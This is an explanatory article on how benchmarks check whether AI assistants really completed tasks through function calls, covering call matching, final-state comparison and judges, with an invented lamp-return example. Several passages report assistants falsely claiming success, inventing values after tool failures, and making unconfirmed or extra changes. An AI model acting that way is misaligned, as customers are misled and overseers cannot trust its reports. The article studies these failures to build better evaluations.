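# Checking whether an AI assistant completed a task through function calls: required calls, final state and live tracking

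## What does it mean for an assistant to complete a task through function calls?

A language model only generates text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. To let an AI assistant cancel bookings or accept returns, a company connects the model to other software through function calling, also known as tool calling. The model writes a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, a separate program carries out the request, and the assistant reports back to the customer in plain language. That report may not match what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline assistant that announced an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database had no record of either. Checking completion means finding out what the assistant did, which involves several different questions.

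In an invented example, a customer of an online shop has received order 17, which contains a lamp ($40) and a rug ($90). The customer wants to return only the lamp and have the refund go to gift card G3. The shop's assistant has four functions: `get_order`, which looks up an order; `return_item(order, items, refund_to)`, which registers a return; `cancel_return(order, items)`, which cancels one; and `transfer_to_human`, which hands the conversation to an employee. If the assistant handles the request correctly, the shop's records will show the lamp marked for return, the refund directed to G3, and the rug unchanged.

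### The loop

The customer writes that she wants to return the lamp from order 17. The shop's application passes her message to the model, along with each function's name, purpose and arguments. The model responds with the function call `get_order(17)`. The application runs the lookup and sends the model the result, which shows that the lamp has arrived and cost $40. The model then asks the customer to confirm the return and the gift card. When she says yes, the model writes a second call, `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`. The application executes it and sends back the result, and the model tells the customer the outcome.

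The *Function calling* guide from OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, describes the same cycle in five steps: the application sends the model a request, the model returns a call, the application runs code, the application sends the output back, and the model produces either a final answer or more calls. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything. The application's developer supplies a description of the function, and the model never receives the code behind it. The model learns about the effect of a call only from what the application sends back. That can be very little, because Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires a result to carry the identifier of the call it answers but makes its content optional.

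A task can be incomplete even when its calls are correctly formatted and the loop has ended. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a call's arguments fit the declared format. This can guarantee that `refund_to` holds a string, but not that it holds the card the customer named. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer, but also when the model hits its length limit or refuses to continue, so the task may still be unfinished.

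The *backend state* is the contents of the records and systems that the functions act on, at a given moment. A *read tool*, such as `get_order`, only looks something up. A *write tool*, such as `return_item` or `cancel_return`, changes stored records. `transfer_to_human` fits neither description well, since it hands the conversation to a person without changing the order. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential test of customer-service assistants, puts its own transfer function in a separate group of functions that don't change the database. The *trace* is the full record of an attempt, with its messages, calls, arguments, results and state changes.

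Developers cannot always rely on a tool's label to tell whether it only reads data or also changes it. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only and assumes that an unmarked tool may change things. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that these marks are hints, and that an untrusted provider could mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Checks should therefore be based on what the function does to the records.

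Last, the *policy* is the written set of rules on which actions the assistant may take, and under what conditions. Suppose the invented lamp shop uses three rules from the retail policy that Yao and colleagues wrote. The assistant may return items only from a delivered order. The refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Before any action that changes the database, the assistant must list the details and get an explicit yes. Suppose also that G3 is already on the customer's account.

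### Five things "done" can mean

*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of assistants that work by speech, argues that choosing a tool differs from executing it, and that executing it does not prove that the state changed as intended. Even checking the new state does not establish whether the user's goal was met. For function calls in general, it helps to separate five possible meanings of "done", since each can be true while the next is false: the assistant wrote a call, the application sent it, the call executed without error, the records changed as intended, and the assistant told the user the truth about the result.

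A call that the assistant writes may never leave the application. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation before operations. If the lamp shop requires an employee to approve every return and the employee clicks "deny", the trace will contain the well-formed call `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, but the order system will never receive it.

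A call may still fail after it is sent. The protocol distinguishes invalid requests, such as a call to a function that does not exist, from errors during execution, such as an outage or an argument that violates a business rule. Its example of an execution error is a departure date in the past. The result of that call has an error flag set to true and another field with the value "complete", which means that the server needs no further input, not that a flight was booked. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, describes the same problem for slow operations, where a job gets the status "completed" even if its result is an error.

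Some errors carry no flag. The functions in Yao and colleagues' retail setting return failures as ordinary text beginning with the word "Error", so a program that checks only for a crash or a flag would miss them. Missing error signals also affect the model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that models mostly report a failure honestly when the result states it, and that they invent values largely when nothing in the input signals a problem.

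A call can run without error and still leave the records wrong. For example, `return_item(17, [rug], G3)` may run smoothly but send back the wrong item. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing assistants in simulated businesses, lists other ways this can happen, such as an update made before the customer has given a required confirmation, or an extra change that breaks the policy. An error-free reply can also arrive before the job is finished because, as Vaswani explains, a server may answer a long-running call at once with a reference number and the status "working". Even if the server acknowledges a request to cancel such a job, the job can still run to the end.

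Finally, the assistant's message may be wrong even when the records are right. Suppose the lamp's return goes through as intended, and the assistant then writes, "Your $40 is back on your credit card." The refund is going to G3, and the shop has registered the return but hasn't paid out any money yet. A customer who believes the message will look for the money in the wrong place. Yao and colleagues treat giving the customer the right information as a separate condition. In one of their tasks, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two alternatives would save her. To pass, the assistant must make the correct return and include both amounts in its replies.

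An assistant can report truthfully without meeting the other criteria. If it writes "I could not register the return" after an outage, the report is true even though the assistant has changed nothing. An assistant can also falsely claim success, even without making a function call. *Empty Commitments* (2026) records the reply "Done! I've set a reminder" from models that had no tool for setting reminders. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a Reddit user complains that an assistant reported a job on 15 files as finished when it had left one of them untouched.

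When a call fails and the model then claims success, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) counts two failures, one in the tool and one in the report. In *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky assistant behaviour, annotators label the action and the later report separately when they occur at different steps. Separating them makes sense because they need different fixes. Better software might prevent the tool from failing, but it would not stop the assistant from misreporting a failure.

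False reports can also end up in an assistant's function calls. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that called a flight booking confirmed without ever verifying it, then created two real calendar events from the details. Another assistant sent an email whose text mentioned an attached handbook, though the same call contained no attachment.

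### What a checkable task has to specify

A program can't check whether "the customer was helped", so someone, usually the test's author, has to write down what counts as completing the task. Six items are enough to define this, and for the lamp example they are as follows.

| Part of the specification | Lamp example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Order 17: lamp ($40) and rug ($90), both delivered, no return on either; gift card G3 on the account |
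| User goal | Return the lamp only, refund to G3 |
| Available tools | `get_order`, `return_item`, `cancel_return`, `transfer_to_human` |
| Required calls | `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)` |
| Forbidden actions | Returning the rug; sending the refund anywhere but G3; registering the return before the customer has said yes |
| Expected final state | Lamp marked for return, refund to G3; rug unchanged |

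The starting state matters because, if an earlier attempt had left the lamp marked for return, an assistant that did nothing would still end in the expected final state. Li and colleagues therefore reset the records before every attempt and keep attempts from sharing data.

The user goal needs more detail than a real customer would volunteer, because in tests a second language model usually plays the customer and has to answer whatever the assistant asks. Yao and colleagues found that if an instruction omits the preferred payment method, this simulated customer can answer differently from one run to the next, so equally competent attempts end in different records. They kept rewriting each instruction until only one outcome was possible. Li and colleagues also separate the opening request from facts that the simulated customer reveals only when asked. In the lamp shop, the customer might open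 with "I want to return something from order 17" and mention G3 only when the assistant raises the refund. An assistant that guesses instead of asking then has a fair chance of being wrong, as it would with a real customer.

Tasks list required calls as well as a final state because some required steps leave no trace in the final records. The two often overlap, since the right call produces the right records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a refund task in which the final records must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, while the calls must include an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer. Verifying the customer's identity may change nothing in the database, so a test that requires this step should look for it in the calls.

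Most forbidden actions come from the policy, and software enforces only some of them. The functions in Yao and colleagues' test reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But the model has to work out from the airline's baggage allowance how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the booking function accepts whatever number it is given. In the lamp shop, `return_item` has no argument for the customer's consent, so it would run whether or not the customer had agreed.

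Once the parts are in place, a *verifier*, the program that compares an attempt with the specification, can reach a verdict. Li and colleagues express theirs as a product. Each check *c*ᵢ yields 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the verdict is

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

so a single failed check brings the whole attempt to 0. A return of the lamp to G3 that also sends back the rug earns no partial credit. This severity suits the customer's point of view (she wanted to keep the rug), but it puts a burden on the author, because one badly written check can sink every correct attempt. Anthropic recommends two safeguards: a task should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently, and the author should supply a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that the task can be done at all.

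### Calls, state and transcript

A check can draw on three kinds of evidence. It can look at the calls, with their arguments and results; at the backend state; or at the transcript, meaning here the messages between customer and assistant. (Anthropic uses "transcript" for the whole trace.)

The calls show what the assistant attempted and what the software sent back, but not whether the records really changed or stayed changed. If the assistant calls `return_item` for the lamp and then calls `cancel_return` a minute later, a search for the required call will find it even though the customer has no return. The calls also don't show whether she agreed beforehand.

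The final state shows what the records contain when the conversation ends, whatever the assistant wrote about them, but not how they got that way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still leave the expected database. Calls to read tools don't change the records, so an assistant that looked through a stranger's orders before getting to the lamp leaves the same final state as one that didn't. The final state also doesn't include what the assistant told the customer.

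The transcript contains the evidence of consent and honesty, including the customer's yes and the sentence about the credit card. But it contains only what the customer and the assistant wrote. The assistant can write "Your return is registered" whether or not the shop's database contains a return, so the transcript alone can't confirm that the return was registered.

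## How are the required calls and their arguments checked?

Function calls are structured data, so a program can compare the calls in a trace with a list that the task's author wrote. Suppose the lamp task's author requires two calls, `get_order(17)` and `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`. The `return_item` call registers the return. The `get_order` call should come before it because the policy allows returns only from delivered orders, and the assistant can't otherwise tell whether order 17 has been delivered.

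### From text to verdict

The comparison starts by parsing the text of a call into a function name and a set of named arguments. A missing bracket can end the check at this step. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses a prompt to repair broken output before scoring it. This may be more lenient than a live shop, where a call that the application can't parse never reaches the order system.

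The checker next compares the function name, which usually has to match exactly, and then the argument names. A required argument must be present, an optional one may be absent, and an argument that the function doesn't have is an error. *RGFC* (2026) scores these points separately and distinguishes an argument name that nearly matches a permitted one from a name that resembles none of them. This can help a developer diagnose the error, because a near match suggests that the model reproduced a name from the function's description inaccurately, while a name with no resemblance suggests that the model made it up.

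The last step is to check each argument's type and value. If `order` should be a number, the checker has to either accept or reject the text "17". The value of `refund_to` has to be G3, not just any card.

When a task needs several calls, the test author also has to decide how to treat order, repeats and extra calls, and tests differ on this. *UniACE* (2026) instructs a language model to apply a well-known leaderboard's rules to calls that can run in parallel. The calls can be in any order, but their number must match exactly. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) checks only whether every expected call has an equivalent among the actual ones. An assistant that returned the lamp correctly and then also returned the rug would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

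The order of calls matters when one call affects another. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. No calculation uses another's result, so any order is correct. For a set of tasks in which each call changes the state that the next one works on, they use a version of their checker that enforces the order.

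### Syntax trees and lists of acceptable values

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the most widely used matcher of this kind. It compares abstract syntax trees. Such a tree is what remains of a line of code once a program has discarded the spaces and punctuation. For `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, the function name sits at the top, with one branch per argument and a value at the end of each branch. The checker compares each part of the tree with an answer key and never runs the function, which is why, as Patil and colleagues explain, the method can cover thousands of functions. (For BFCL's longer conversations, which run in simulated systems, the check compares states after each turn instead.)

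The answer key lists acceptable values for each argument, and a value passes if it is on the list. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to running the test, shows these keys in a separate folder named `possible_answer`. For the lamp task, the acceptable values would be 17 for `order`, `[lamp]` for `items` and G3 for `refund_to`. If the shop's software also accepted stock numbers, the author could add the lamp's stock number as a second acceptable value for `items`.

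This only helps with variants the author thought of. Everything else has to fit strict rules. For example, *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), which uses the same kind of matching to train models, compares lists in order and fails a group of calls if any one of them is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues reviewed calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and found that many were correct. A book search with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" failed because the answer key listed them in the opposite order. Another call failed for leaving out the page number, although the function's documentation gave the expected value, 0, as the default. A call with "15 June" failed because the key had "15th June". The answer lists were also ambiguous when an argument was itself a list of lists, since `[[lamp], [rug]]` could mean "either the lamp or the rug" or a single value made of two lists. BFCL's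 checker always treats it as alternatives, so a call with exactly the intended value can fail.

The replacement for BFCL's checker ignores list order and differences in punctuation and date format, reads default values from the documentation, and uses the function's declared types to tell alternatives from nested lists. When both checkers grade the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat, they give similar scores on BFCL's own single-turn tasks (84% and 87% correct). On Glaive, another dataset, BFCL's checker accepts 44% of answers and the replacement accepts 88%. A low score can therefore result from a mismatch between the checker and the data as well as from a weak model.

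### Why lookups and changes need different rules

A call's syntax tree doesn't show whether the function reads a record or changes one, but mistakes in the two have very different consequences. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) is a test built around this difference. It has 78 scripted conversations and 28 simulated tools for things like email, calendars and alarms, and each tool is labeled as acting on the world or not.

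For write tools, ToolTalk compares arguments using a separate function for each tool. Email recipients match if they are the same people in any order. For free text, such as the body of a message, the checker uses a small language model to turn both versions into vectors and accepts them as a match if their cosine similarity (how closely the vectors point in the same direction) is above 0.9. An optional argument has to match only if the reference call includes it; otherwise, the assistant may give it any value.

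For read tools, the checker ignores the arguments and compares the results, because different searches can lead to the same record. If `get_order` also accepted an email address, an assistant could find order 17 either way, and the difference wouldn't matter to the customer. Results would be a poor test for write tools, because `return_item` might output "registered" whether the refund was going to the right gift card or the wrong one.

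ToolTalk counts an extra lookup as inefficient but doesn't fail the conversation, since the lookup may turn up something useful, whereas an unmatched write that runs without error does fail it. Farn and Shin give the example of a wrongly deleted alarm that causes the user to oversleep, and they point out that an assistant can't reverse every action even if it notices the mistake.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) offers some support for checking lookups less strictly. It compared how often different kinds of calls occurred in passing and failing attempts. The difference was 67 percentage points for calls that exactly matched a reference call but only 0.1 points for read-only calls, so whether an assistant looked something up is almost no help in predicting whether it will succeed.

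The rule for reads has two weaknesses. It counts two unrelated searches as equivalent if both return "no results". A lookup can also do harm by opening a stranger's order, so a shop concerned about privacy would have to list such lookups as forbidden actions.

### Precision, recall and success

Let *G* be the set of required calls, *P* the set of calls that the assistant made, and *M* the set of matches between them, where each required call can match only once. Then

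precision = |*M*| / |*P*|

recall = |*M*| / |*G*|

Precision is the share of the assistant's calls that the task required, and recall is the share of the required calls that the assistant made. ToolTalk adds *I*, the set of incorrect writes: those that match nothing in *G* and run without error. The conversation succeeds only if nothing is missing and nothing was wrongly changed:

success = 1 if |*M*| = |*G*| and |*I*| = 0; otherwise 0

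The table below applies these formulas to four attempts at the lamp task, matching both functions by their arguments and assuming that the customer has a second gift card, G4, on her account. The last two columns each add one condition to the basic rule for success.

| Attempt | Calls in the order made | Precision | Recall | Success | …if extra calls fail | …if order counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
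| Exact | `get_order(17)`, `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)` | 2/2 | 2/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong gift card | `get_order(17)`, `return_item(17, [lamp], G4)` | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No | No |
| Extra lookup | `get_order(17)`, `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, `get_order(17)` | 2/3 | 2/2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other order | `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, `get_order(17)` | 2/2 | 2/2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The wrong-card attempt still scores one half on both measures, although the one call that mattered to the customer was wrong. An assistant can therefore get a respectable average recall over many tasks from its lookups, even if it gets the important calls wrong. Precision can instead make an assistant look worse than it is. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, succeeded in 86% of ToolTalk's easy conversations with a precision of only 42%, because most of its unnecessary calls did no damage.

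In the attempt with the other order, the assistant registered the return before it knew whether the lamp had arrived, and the records came out right by luck. Whether to fail it depends on whether the author wants to test the policy or the outcome. ToolTalk's rule for reads might fail it by accident. If `get_order` lists returns, a lookup made after the return would show the lamp as already marked, unlike the author's lookup. The assistant's lookup would then match nothing, and recall would drop to one half.

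### Scoring calls inside a conversation

These checks assume that the assistant reaches the point where the required call makes sense. In a real conversation, it may ask a different question than the test author expected, get a different answer, and reach a situation the list of required calls doesn't cover.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring one step at a time. Human annotators wrote 109 conversations, playing both customer and assistant, and included realistic customer behavior. In one, a customer books a flight to Naples and then explains that it should have been Naples, Florida. In each of the 506 test cases, the model receives a conversation up to just before a function call and must produce the next call or calls. Each case starts from the human-written history, so a mistake in one case can't affect later ones.

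The test scores calls with a version of BFCL's tree comparison that allows partial credit for text values. A model trained to compare texts scores how well each text value agrees with the reference, while function names, argument names and other values either match or don't. When a step needs several calls in a row, the test multiplies their scores, so two calls at 0.9 each give 0.81. Of the models tested at the time, all now long out of date, the best scored about 40% overall, and nearly all failed on chains of three or more calls.

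Soft scoring works better for a message to a colleague than for an identifier. "G3" and "G4" are both short pieces of text, so a similarity model could give partial credit for the wrong gift card. Agarwal and colleagues apply their similarity test only to text of more than one word, which excludes card numbers.

Starting from a perfect history also has a drawback, as Alkhouli and colleagues acknowledge. The model can imitate the correct calls from earlier in the conversation, which may inflate its scores in later turns. It also never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. Such a score measures how well a model picks the next call when everything has gone right so far, but not how well it helps a customer whose conversation has already gone wrong.

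The reference calls can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed the 506 cases and corrected the expected calls in 71 of them. They also changed the conversation in 86, nearly always because the customer gave a date without a year but the reference call included a specific year. A model that chose a different year, or sensibly asked which year the customer meant, would have failed.

### Accepting equivalent values

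Fixed rules are enough to handle many differences in format. Before comparing two calls, the checker in the work on multi-turn training sorts the contents of nested arguments, treats "123" and 123 as the same value, and drops empty fields. Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can't match "NYC" with "New York".

A language model can judge whether two calls with different arguments are equivalent. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) has a model compare both calls and decide whether they would produce the same result for the user, with "NYC" as an example of an acceptable variant. But the model may be too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong language model as a judge for their own data and dropped it, partly because it often approved calls in which a value was subtly wrong.

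*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a test with 3,000 Chinese-language requests, tries to prevent this by restricting what the judge may decide. Function names must match exactly before the judge considers any arguments. The judge then compares each set of arguments with the reference call and may consult the user's request only to interpret the wording, so it can't pass a call merely because it looks plausible. Aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers are acceptable. Dates are checked more strictly, so a range of several days doesn't match a single day. In the lamp shop example, an account number would need to be checked just as strictly.

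Giving the judge a reference matters a great deal. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that judge whether an argument is right without an answer key. In one case, an assistant used the correct rental car ID, which it had found in a long search result. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of that result, which did not include the ID, and all four judges shown in the example rejected it. Missing text was not the only problem, because the judges also accepted correct values less often when they came from a default in the function's description, which the judges could read in full, than when they appeared in the conversation. The gap ranged from 14 to 51 percentage points, depending on the judge.

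Ma and colleagues then hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view. They measured how reliably each judge scored correct values above wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four judges scored between 92 and nearly 100 when the source was visible, but only between 40 and 49 when it was hidden. To fix this, they had a separate model read the whole history, without seeing the assistant's answer, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. Given that note, the same judges scored above 98.

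This may help to explain why the language model that Alkhouli and colleagues used in CONFETTI to flag invented arguments accepted only 83% of the arguments written by human annotators. Some of the rejected arguments were probably real mistakes, given how many expected calls later needed correcting. Others may have been correct values that nobody had stated, like the gift card number when a customer asks for the refund on "my gift card". *RGFC* uses a simpler method that looks for each value in the user's own words, and it has a related problem because it can penalise a valid paraphrase.

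A judge that relies on a reference can also be misled by a bad one. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values when given text that appeared to support them. The largest judge accepted two. A good judge therefore doesn't reduce a test writer's need to check the answer key.

### What call matching catches, and what it wrongly rejects

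The best argument for call matching is that it shows where an attempt went wrong. If the refund went to G4, the comparison shows a mismatch in `refund_to` in the second call. Xu, Julius and colleagues sort failures into missed calls, calls made when none was appropriate, and wrong arguments, each of which needs a different fix. Farn and Shin similarly classified the turns that GPT-4 failed in 2023. In 32% the model had called a function before the user supplied the necessary details, in 42% it had planned badly, for instance by leaving out a tool, and in 26% it had chosen the right tool but used it incorrectly. They also saw models claim to have finished a task without calling anything, which call matching detects because recall is zero. Call matching can also enforce steps that don't change the records, such as the identity check in Anthropic's refund task.

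The main objection is that a task often has more than one correct route. Suppose the customer wants to return both the lamp and the rug. The assistant can make one call with `[lamp, rug]` or two calls with one item each, and if the shop's software treats both routes alike, the records end up identical. But if the matcher's list contains only the single call, an assistant that makes two calls leaves the required call unmatched and adds two unlisted writes, so recall is zero and the attempt fails. Tolerance for equivalent values doesn't help, because neither of the two calls is equivalent to the required one.

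Recovery from a mistake causes the same difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues looked at BFCL tasks in which the check compares only the final state of each turn. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of the correct turns included at least one failed call. Their setup kept most models calling functions after the work was done, which may have added some of those failures. For Kimi-K2.5, the one model that usually stopped by itself, the share was 17.5%. A rule that required the exact number of calls would have failed these turns even though they ended in the correct state.

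An author can reduce the problem by listing several acceptable sequences, but the number of sequences grows quickly with the length of the task. It is usually safer to require only the calls that every correct sequence must contain, such as the identity check. This works only if a separate check confirms that the lamp is marked for return.

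## How is the final state compared with the intended one?

A final-state check compares the backend state at the end of the conversation with the state that a correct attempt would have produced. It doesn't consider which calls led to that state, so an assistant that returns two items in two calls can pass just like one that returns both in a single call. If the shop's records show the lamp marked for return and the refund going to G3, the customer has no reason to care which calls the assistant made.

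### Replaying the reference calls

Yao and colleagues brought this method to customer-service conversations with τ-bench in 2024. Whoever writes a task also lists its *reference calls*, the calls a correct assistant would make to change the database. The lamp task needs only `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, since lookups don't change the database. The assistant works on a fresh copy of the database, talking with the simulated customer until the customer ends the conversation. A program runs the reference calls on a second fresh copy to produce the *reference state*. The assistant scores 1 for its actions if the two databases end up identical, and 0 otherwise.

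The comparison works only if the same call always has the same effect. This is true in τ-bench, because its tools are deterministic functions. If the lamp shop's software gave every return a random reference number, two correct attempts would leave different records. The author would then have to fix the numbers in advance or leave them out of the comparison.

To check for required information, such as the two amounts in the water bottle task, the test searches the assistant's messages for text that the author listed beforehand. The score for a conversation is

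score = database match × required information given

where each factor is 0 or 1. Suppose the customer asks how much money she will get back, and the author lists "40" as required information. An assistant that returns the lamp correctly but never mentions the amount scores 1 × 0 = 0. The search is fast and always gives the same result, but it is crude. "$140" also contains the characters "40".

Requiring an identical database is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome, and ensuring this takes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed every task with a success rate at or near zero, because the task itself could be flawed. They also kept the shop's rules simple. For example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Mistakes can still get through, and a wrong reference call produces a wrong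 reference state. The latest version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, corrects more than 75 expected actions, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests.

### When the customer can act too

In the lamp shop, only the assistant can change the records, but in technical support the customer has to carry out some of the repairs. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer of a phone company 15 tools that read the state of a simulated phone and 15 that change it. The assistant can enable roaming on the account, for example, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The state to check therefore consists of two databases, the company's and the phone's.

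Barres and colleagues build the phone tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it (turning airplane mode on), a function that repairs it (turning airplane mode off) and an assertion that tests the result (the phone has service). A program combines these faults into 2,285 tasks, and the test uses a sample of 114. For each task, the program runs the repairs and confirms that every assertion then holds. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last repair, so an assistant that makes none or only some of the repairs can't pass.

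τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them. The database comparison and the search for required information come from τ-bench. Barres and colleagues added assertions about the final state, assertions in plain language about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), and a search of the trace for each reference call. The phone tasks count only the assertions about the final state. If the phone works at the end, the assistant passes, whatever it told the customer along the way.

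Papers disagree about how the retail and airline tasks are scored. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success on these tasks as passing both the database comparison and the information check. But Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, report that the main score leaves out the information check and the search for reference calls in most tasks. They use the final state alone. Comparing published τ²-bench scores therefore requires knowing which checks each score includes.

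Success on the phone tasks depends only on the end state, so Barres and colleagues could also run them with the assistant controlling both the phone and the company's systems. When the assistant had to guide a customer instead, success on a single attempt was around 20% lower. Some failures therefore come from the difficulty of getting another person to do the right thing, even when the assistant can work out the repair.

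Models from 2025 did poorly on these tasks, but newer ones do much better. Keren and colleagues measured success rates between 82% and 94% for Gemini-3-Flash, depending on the domain. They then built harder tasks for the same three domains, with vaguer customers and misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. The same model succeeded on between 28% and 61% of these. The scoring method was the same, so a high score under a final-state check is weak evidence of how a model will do on harder tasks.

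### Comparing everything or testing conditions

A benchmark author can write *state conditions*, which are yes-or-no tests on the final records, instead of comparing whole databases. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, does this for assistants that write code to operate nine simulated apps, including versions of Gmail and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), each task has several handwritten conditions on the final database, all of which must hold. Li and colleagues note that AppWorld's tests accept alternative solutions and detect collateral changes.

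Conditions that cover only the customer's goal can miss those changes. For the lamp task, an author might require that the lamp be marked for return and that its refund go to G3. An assistant that also sent back the rug would meet both conditions. To catch this, the author needs a third condition for the rug, and more for the other orders, the other customers and everything else in the database.

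Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, solve this with a general rule. Their test has 224 tasks on replicas of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A program saves every table before and after the attempt and sorts the differences into added, deleted and changed records. Each condition then names a kind of difference, a table, the required field values and how many records should match. Finally, every difference must either fall under one of the conditions or involve a field that the author has chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If *D* is the set of all differences and *E* is the set that the conditions and ignored fields account for, then

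clean = 1 if *D* \ *E* is empty; otherwise 0

where *D* \ *E* means the differences in *D* that are not in *E*. The program multiplies the task's score by this value. An assistant that meets eight of ten conditions but also deletes an unrelated record gets 0 out of 10.

The table below applies these methods to the lamp task. It assumes that the shop has added an optional staff note field to each return, that the reference call leaves the field empty, and that the author has excluded the field from the strictest set of conditions.

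| Attempt | Whole database must match | Two conditions about the lamp | Same conditions, and no other change except to notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp returned, refund to G3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lamp returned, refund to G4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Lamp returned to G3, rug returned too | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lamp returned to G3, with the note "too bright" | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The rule that Yao and colleagues give for τ-bench requires the whole database to match, so the returned rug would fail there too. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses unrelated changes, which doesn't fit that rule. The methods differ on the note. A whole-database comparison counts every difference as an error, so the test author doesn't have to predict what could go wrong, but an assistant fails for adding a harmless remark. Ignoring the note avoids this but misses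 an assistant that copies the customer's address into it.

The two methods can also give different results when the assistant corrects a mistake. Suppose the assistant returns both items by accident, notices, and calls `cancel_return` for the rug. If the shop's software deletes cancelled returns, the final database matches the reference state and the attempt passes. If it keeps a record with the status "cancelled", the databases differ and the attempt fails, even though the customer gets what she wanted. A condition such as "the rug has no active return" would be met in both cases. The test's author has to decide whether the leftover record matters.

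Neither method covers changes outside the saved tables. Pysklo and colleagues, for instance, leave notifications out of their replicas because the assistant can't observe them. A real shop might already have emailed the customer about the mistaken return of the rug, and restoring the order would not undo that.

Scoring also depends on whether partly finished tasks get credit. Pysklo and colleagues report both the share of tasks an assistant completes without unwanted side effects and a score that gives credit for each condition it meets. Grok-4.1-Fast scores slightly higher than Gemini-3-Flash on partial credit (74.9 against 73.8) but completes far fewer tasks (52% against 67%). The completion rate is more useful for someone who needs a task finished.

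### Side effects and the verdict in Thinkingbox

Li and colleagues built Thinkingbox, a Microsoft project, around the changes that an assistant leaves behind. After each attempt, a program extracts the side effects:

*e* = Δ(*B*₀, *B*₁, *ρ*)

Here *B*₀ is the backend state at the start, *B*₁ is the state at the end, *ρ* is the trace, and Δ is the extraction program for the task. After a correct attempt at the lamp task, *e* contains one change, the return of the lamp with the refund to G3. If the assistant also returned the rug, *e* contains two changes.

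The verdict is a product of checks. Each check *c*ᵢ(*B*₁, *e*, *ρ*) may use the final state, these side effects and the trace. For the lamp, *c*₁ could test whether the right return exists, and *c*₂ could test whether *e* contains anything else.

This design would let an author write very different conditions for every task, but on all 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the main check compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the reference one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. If the hashes differ, the program lists the fields and records that don't match. Assistants in these tasks also write free text, such as descriptions of support tickets, so the comparison presumably leaves some fields out. In one published failure, the assistant wrote its own ticket description, and the only reported mismatch was in the ticket's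 status.

For 30 of the tasks, a language model also answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the assistant's final message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The booking starts with no special requests, and the support ticket is open. By the end, the request must be on the booking and the ticket must be solved, with the right resolution recorded. The assistant must also tell the guest that a quiet room depends on availability. Because the assistant could phrase this in many ways, a language model judges only this point.

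The other 477 tasks don't check the final message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. In the lamp shop, the false sentence about the credit card would not change the verdict. The researchers accepted this so that the main result would not depend on a language model's judgment.

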